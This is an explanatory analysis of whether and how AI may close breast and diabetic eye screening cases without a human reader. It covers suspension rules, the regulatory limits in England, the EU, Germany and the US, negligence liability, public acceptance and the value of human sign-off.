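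The rule for starting the AI should differ from the rule for stopping it. Before launch, people still read every case, so the programme can wait until the upper bound on the miss rate falls below its limit. If it used the same rule after launch and started a fresh count, it would suspend the AI on the first day, because a few audits always give a wide bound. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* describes this problem, in which a wide upper bound triggers the fallback even though the risk is acceptable. After launch, the programme should suspend the AI when there is evidence that misses have increased. Under this rule, a real increase can go unnoticed for a while.

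Suspending the AI also requires enough readers to take over its cases. If AI closed half of England's screening cases unread and the whole programme had to stop using it, readers would face more than 40,000 extra reads a week. Suspending it on one machine or at one site at a time is much easier. A national programme would need an agreed plan for delaying invitations if every site had to stop using it.

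Before AI can go back to closing cases from a machine without a human reading them, the service has to show that AI can still find cancers on that machine's images. Moving the threshold until AI closes the usual share of cases isn't enough, because the Philips machines had poor sensitivity even with their own threshold. The 35 cancers from those machines would just about support a guarantee of 90% sensitivity if AI performed well enough on them, but a guarantee of 99% would take 299 cancers. Until a programme has collected that many, people would have to keep reading the images.

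## Who may permit AI to act alone, and who answers for a missed case?

Strong evidence that AI misses few cancers does not entitle a service to stop reading mammograms. Vara's European certificate lets the company sell its software for closing normal cases unread. A service that wants to use it that way also needs national law and its programme's standards to allow it, and a local clinical lead to approve the threshold. Each permission has limits, which become hard clauses in the routing rule:

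| Permission | Example of a limit | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Device authorisation | The FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | If the patient has had such a diagnosis, ignore the AI result |
| National law | In England, only trained people may be responsible for evaluating an X-ray | Block "close" until a person has read the images |
| Programme standards | The English breast programme requires two human readers | Block "close" until two people have read the images, except in an approved trial |
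| Local approval | The clinical lead has approved certain machines and one software version | For any other machine or version, treat the score as missing |

When several rules apply, a screening service must meet the strictest one. Suppose AI replaces the second reader when it agrees with the first reader that there is no reason for recall. Closing the case then satisfies English law, because one person has read the images, but it breaks the programme's standard. EDITH can use this workflow because it is an approved trial, but an ordinary service cannot.

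Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, notes that using a device without regulatory approval can be strong evidence of negligence. Approval alone is not enough, as the NHS has identified 29 compliance steps for introducing AI, 20 of them required by law. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* describes a UK national commission's proposal to manage updates through plans that limit future changes to a product in advance, an approach the FDA already uses. A clinical lead would still need to test each new version on local images.

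### Forbidden or not recommended

English law treats mammograms and retinal photographs differently because a mammogram exposes a woman to ionising radiation. The NHS's *Complying with the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)* explains that only qualified and trained people can be responsible for evaluating such an exposure. It adds that AI may legally only support human decisions, not replace them, which makes it hard to argue that a radiologist who approves a threshold is responsible for every case below it.

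A retinal camera uses ordinary light, so these regulations don't apply to diabetic eye screening. The main obstacle there is that the UK National Screening Committee does not recommend automated grading, but it could reverse that position without a change in the law. Scotland already uses an automated grader, iGrading M, for the first level of grading, according to the UK National Screening Committee (2021).

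The UK National Screening Committee's reasons have not always been about accuracy. Macdonald and colleagues, some of whom work with the committee, write that its 2021 review found certain products safe and better value than human grading, but also found that social and ethical questions needed more work. The committee describes the review as finding too little evidence for widespread use. Both accounts can be true, because a product can be accurate enough before anyone knows how it will affect patients and staff.

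The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, tells providers in *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* that AI can enhance human decision making but not replace it. Taken literally, this would prevent the eye screening programme from closing cases without a person reading the retinal photographs. The commission does not approve individual technologies, so the programme would need to agree with it on what the principle means in practice.

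In breast screening, programme policy adds to the legal restriction. Public Health England's *Advice for NHS breast screening services on the use of AI* (2021) limited AI to research and said that the UK National Screening Committee would treat its introduction as a major modification, with an evidence review and a public consultation. Services needed approval from their regional commissioners and a research committee to join a study. At the time, there was no published evidence that AI matched two human readers. MASAI and other studies have since provided some, but this does not by itself lift the restriction. The committee's *Breast cancer* page still cites a 2021 review that asked for more evidence, and says the committee helped to set up EDITH.

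NHS England promises that a specialist will still see every scan, so the two AI workflows in EDITH could become routine through a change in programme policy. Letting AI close mammograms that no specialist has read would need a change in the law as well.

Other countries draw the line in different places:

| | May AI close a case that nobody has read? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| England, mammograms | No | Radiation law and programme standards |
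| England, retinal photographs | Not recommended | The committee has not approved a change to the programme |
| Germany, mammograms | Not within the national programme | A national directive requires two doctors to read each one |
| United States, retinal photographs | Yes, with an authorised device | The FDA has authorised devices for this use |
| United States, mammograms | No | Federal rules require each report to name the physician who interpreted the images |

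The American contrast reflects more than the software's accuracy. The FDA authorised IDx-DR to give a result by itself, but it has cleared mammography software to help a radiologist. A company that wanted to replace the radiologist would need a different authorisation and would still be subject to the rule about naming a physician.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats medical software as high-risk if an outside body must assess it under the medical device rules. According to Berz, that covers most diagnostic AI. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to disregard a result or stop the system.

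The EU AI Act does not require a person to check each result from a screening AI. It does require at least two people to confirm a match in remote biometric identification, so legislators could have written a similar rule for medical images. A screening programme might therefore satisfy Article 14, which covers human oversight, with regular audits and the power to suspend the AI, although no court has settled the point.

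The duties for AI in medical devices begin later than 2026, the year Berz gives as the Act's starting date. The Act originally set them to begin in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. On either date, Article 14 does not yet bind a breast screening product in late 2026. Once it applies, it will not override a national rule that requires one or two human readers.

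### The European Society of Breast Imaging

Professional recommendations are not directly binding, but they influence what programmes adopt and what courts consider reasonable. The European Society of Breast Imaging recommends that radiologists treat AI as an optional aid, whose findings they may accept or overrule without giving a reason in their report (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025, *ESR Essentials*). The society cautiously supports AI in mammography screening and thinks it could at least partly replace one of the two readers, provided that services monitor recalls, biopsies and cancers detected. It considers the evidence insufficient to recommend AI for tomosynthesis, though radiologists may use it while they read.

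These recommendations fit a workflow with one human reader but not rule-out, because a radiologist cannot overrule the AI on a case they never see.

The society made AI optional because no study had shown better long-term outcomes. MASAI's interval cancer results came out later and weaken that reason somewhat. But a radiologist read every mammogram in that trial, so the results do not support letting AI close cases that no radiologist has read.

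### Does greater accuracy oblige a doctor to follow AI?

Berz argues that an English court deciding whether a doctor was negligent in wrongly overruling an AI would ask whether the decision was reasonable, even if the AI is more accurate than doctors on average. Under *Bolam* (1957), doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must be logical.

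A doctor cannot tell from an AI's average performance whether it is right about a particular patient, especially if the doctor cannot see how it reached its result. Berz concludes that a duty to use or follow AI arises only if an institution such as the NHS has endorsed the tool and doctors know enough about it, and about each result, to judge when to rely on it.

The London arbitration experiment supports this caution. In some cases where arbitrators wrongly overruled the AI, the AI had drawn boxes only around the wrong areas. An arbitrator who looked there and saw nothing suspicious acted reasonably, even though the woman had cancer.

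The protection has limits. Courts treat national guidelines as evidence of good practice and expect a doctor who departs from them to explain why. If the NHS adopted MASAI's rule of recalling women with the top 1% of scores by default, an arbitrator who cleared one of them without recording a reason could be hard to defend. Following the European society's advice that no explanation is necessary would then be risky. *Bolitho* also allows a court to find that a common practice has become illogical, so doctors could not ignore a proven tool indefinitely.

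Berz's argument is also much weaker for a programme than for a doctor. A programme chooses one workflow for millions of women before it has seen any of their images, so it has to rely mostly on average results. It still has to check that a better average does not hide worse results for some groups. Berz argues that if AI is known to perform worse for a group, a patient in that group may be entitled to know. This could have applied to women whom the Swiss services examined on Philips machines, where the AI missed far more cancers. It is less clear that it applies to the women of mixed ethnicity in the London study, because the apparent difference could have been due to chance.

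### A cancer in a case that nobody read

If a programme is allowed to let AI close cases, and a woman whose images no human read is diagnosed with breast cancer a year later, she cannot sue the software. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal body chaired by the Master of the Rolls, has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. To win a negligence claim, she would have to show that a person or organisation acted unreasonably and that this probably caused her harm.

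She might find it easier than most women with interval cancers to show that a reader would have caught the tumour. Few interval cancers in England are ones that most readers would have caught, but radiologists had found more than half of the cancers in cases that AI would have closed at Bernstein and colleagues' lower threshold. She would also need to show that earlier treatment would probably have made a difference.

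Proving that someone acted unreasonably would be harder, and the argument would differ for each possible defendant.

If AI acting alone misses a woman's cancer, it is the programme that decided nobody would read her images. Choosing a threshold that misses some cancers is not negligent for that reason alone, since human readers miss some too. The programme would have a good defence if it had weighed the expected misses against the benefits and experts supported its choice, but a poor one if it had ignored an alarm or used the AI with an imaging machine without first testing the two together.

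The manufacturer knows most about how the software works and where it fails. It would struggle to defend a claim if the product performed worse than it had promised in its documents, or if it had failed to warn services about a known problem. A contract can settle how the manufacturer and the hospital share the cost of a claim, but it does not change what the woman has to prove. The UK commission recommended that contracts allocate responsibilities clearly.

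The clinician who approved the threshold is easy to identify but may have had little control over the AI. A clinical lead can read the validation study, test the AI on local images and refuse to use it, but cannot inspect the training data or correct the model. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors, warns that clinicians could become a "liability sink", taking the blame for risks they cannot realistically manage.

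The American Medical Association would divide responsibility more sensibly, according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). On that basis, the programme would usually answer for the decision to leave cases unread, the manufacturer for undisclosed faults, and the clinical lead for the local checks. The framework is not binding, even in the United States.

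English law is less settled. The UK commission's call for evidence drew responses from 761 people and organisations, and between 77% and 88% of each group of respondents thought the legal framework was insufficient or had significant gaps. The UK's medical device regulator has accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, but Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that this does not immediately change the law.

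Good records would help whichever party was in the right. Berz argues that courts may draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep or disclose evidence under its control. For every case that AI closes, a programme should therefore keep the images, the score, the software version, the threshold in force that day and the name of whoever approved it. Without the score and threshold, nobody could tell whether the AI misjudged the images or the routing rule sent the case the wrong way.

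### Would people accept a result from AI alone?

The evidence suggests that most people want a human involved. *Workload reduction of digital breast tomosynthesis screening using artificial intelligence* (Dahlblom, Dustler and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which women attending screening expected human involvement in every decision. In polling for the Royal College of Radiologists, 80% of respondents supported some use of AI in radiology, as long as there was sufficient clinical oversight. That support was conditional and covered radiology in general, so the figure does not show how many people would refuse a screening result from AI alone.

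People may also answer differently once they know the alternative. A woman might prefer a radiologist to AI but prefer AI to a three-month wait. People's behaviour in trials is also informative, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants in MASAI and the Tanzanian trial did not have to accept a result that no person had checked or explained. Hardly any women opted out of MASAI, but a radiologist read all their images. In the Tanzanian trial, many people acted on an immediate AI result, but a health worker had discussed it with them.

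Dahlblom and colleagues' simulation shows that keeping a human reader involved can lead to false recalls. In the simulated workflow, two radiologists read the full tomosynthesis scans of the 30% of women with the highest AI scores. For everyone else, one radiologist reads a simpler image made from the same scan, partly because women expect a human read and the law may require one. Among these 10,320 lower-risk women, the single reads found six cancers and led to 101 false recalls. A programme that keeps such reads mainly for public confidence should tell women about the false recalls.

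### When a signature becomes a formality

Critics of mandatory human sign-off argue that it can protect an institution without protecting patients. A radiologist who clicks through hundreds of cases that AI has already classified as normal may meet the legal requirement without really making a second judgement. In the NHS eye-tracking experiment, when readers could see the AI's marks, they caught far fewer of the cancers it had missed. A radiologist can then take the blame for an error that the workflow made harder to see. Regulation can assign responsibility, but ai@cam (2026) argues that the practices that develop in diagnostic pathways will also shape how AI is used.

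Defenders reply that a signature gives the patient someone who must answer for the result. A radiologist can explain a decision, lose a licence or be sued, and so has a reason to look carefully. Radiologists also find some cancers when they read low-scoring cases, as they did in PRAIM and in Denmark.

Those cancers justify a read in which someone examines the images and has time to disagree, but not a signature alone. Signing off without a proper look is worse than openly letting AI close the case, because it misleads the woman about who checked her images and shifts the blame to someone who had no fair chance of finding the cancer.

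A programme can keep someone answerable without requiring a signature on every case by naming a clinical lead who approves the threshold, sees the audit results and can stop the AI. That person controls more of the risk than a radiologist who signs off hundreds of results in a session. But the lead never sees individual mammograms, so they cannot catch a cancer that the AI misses.
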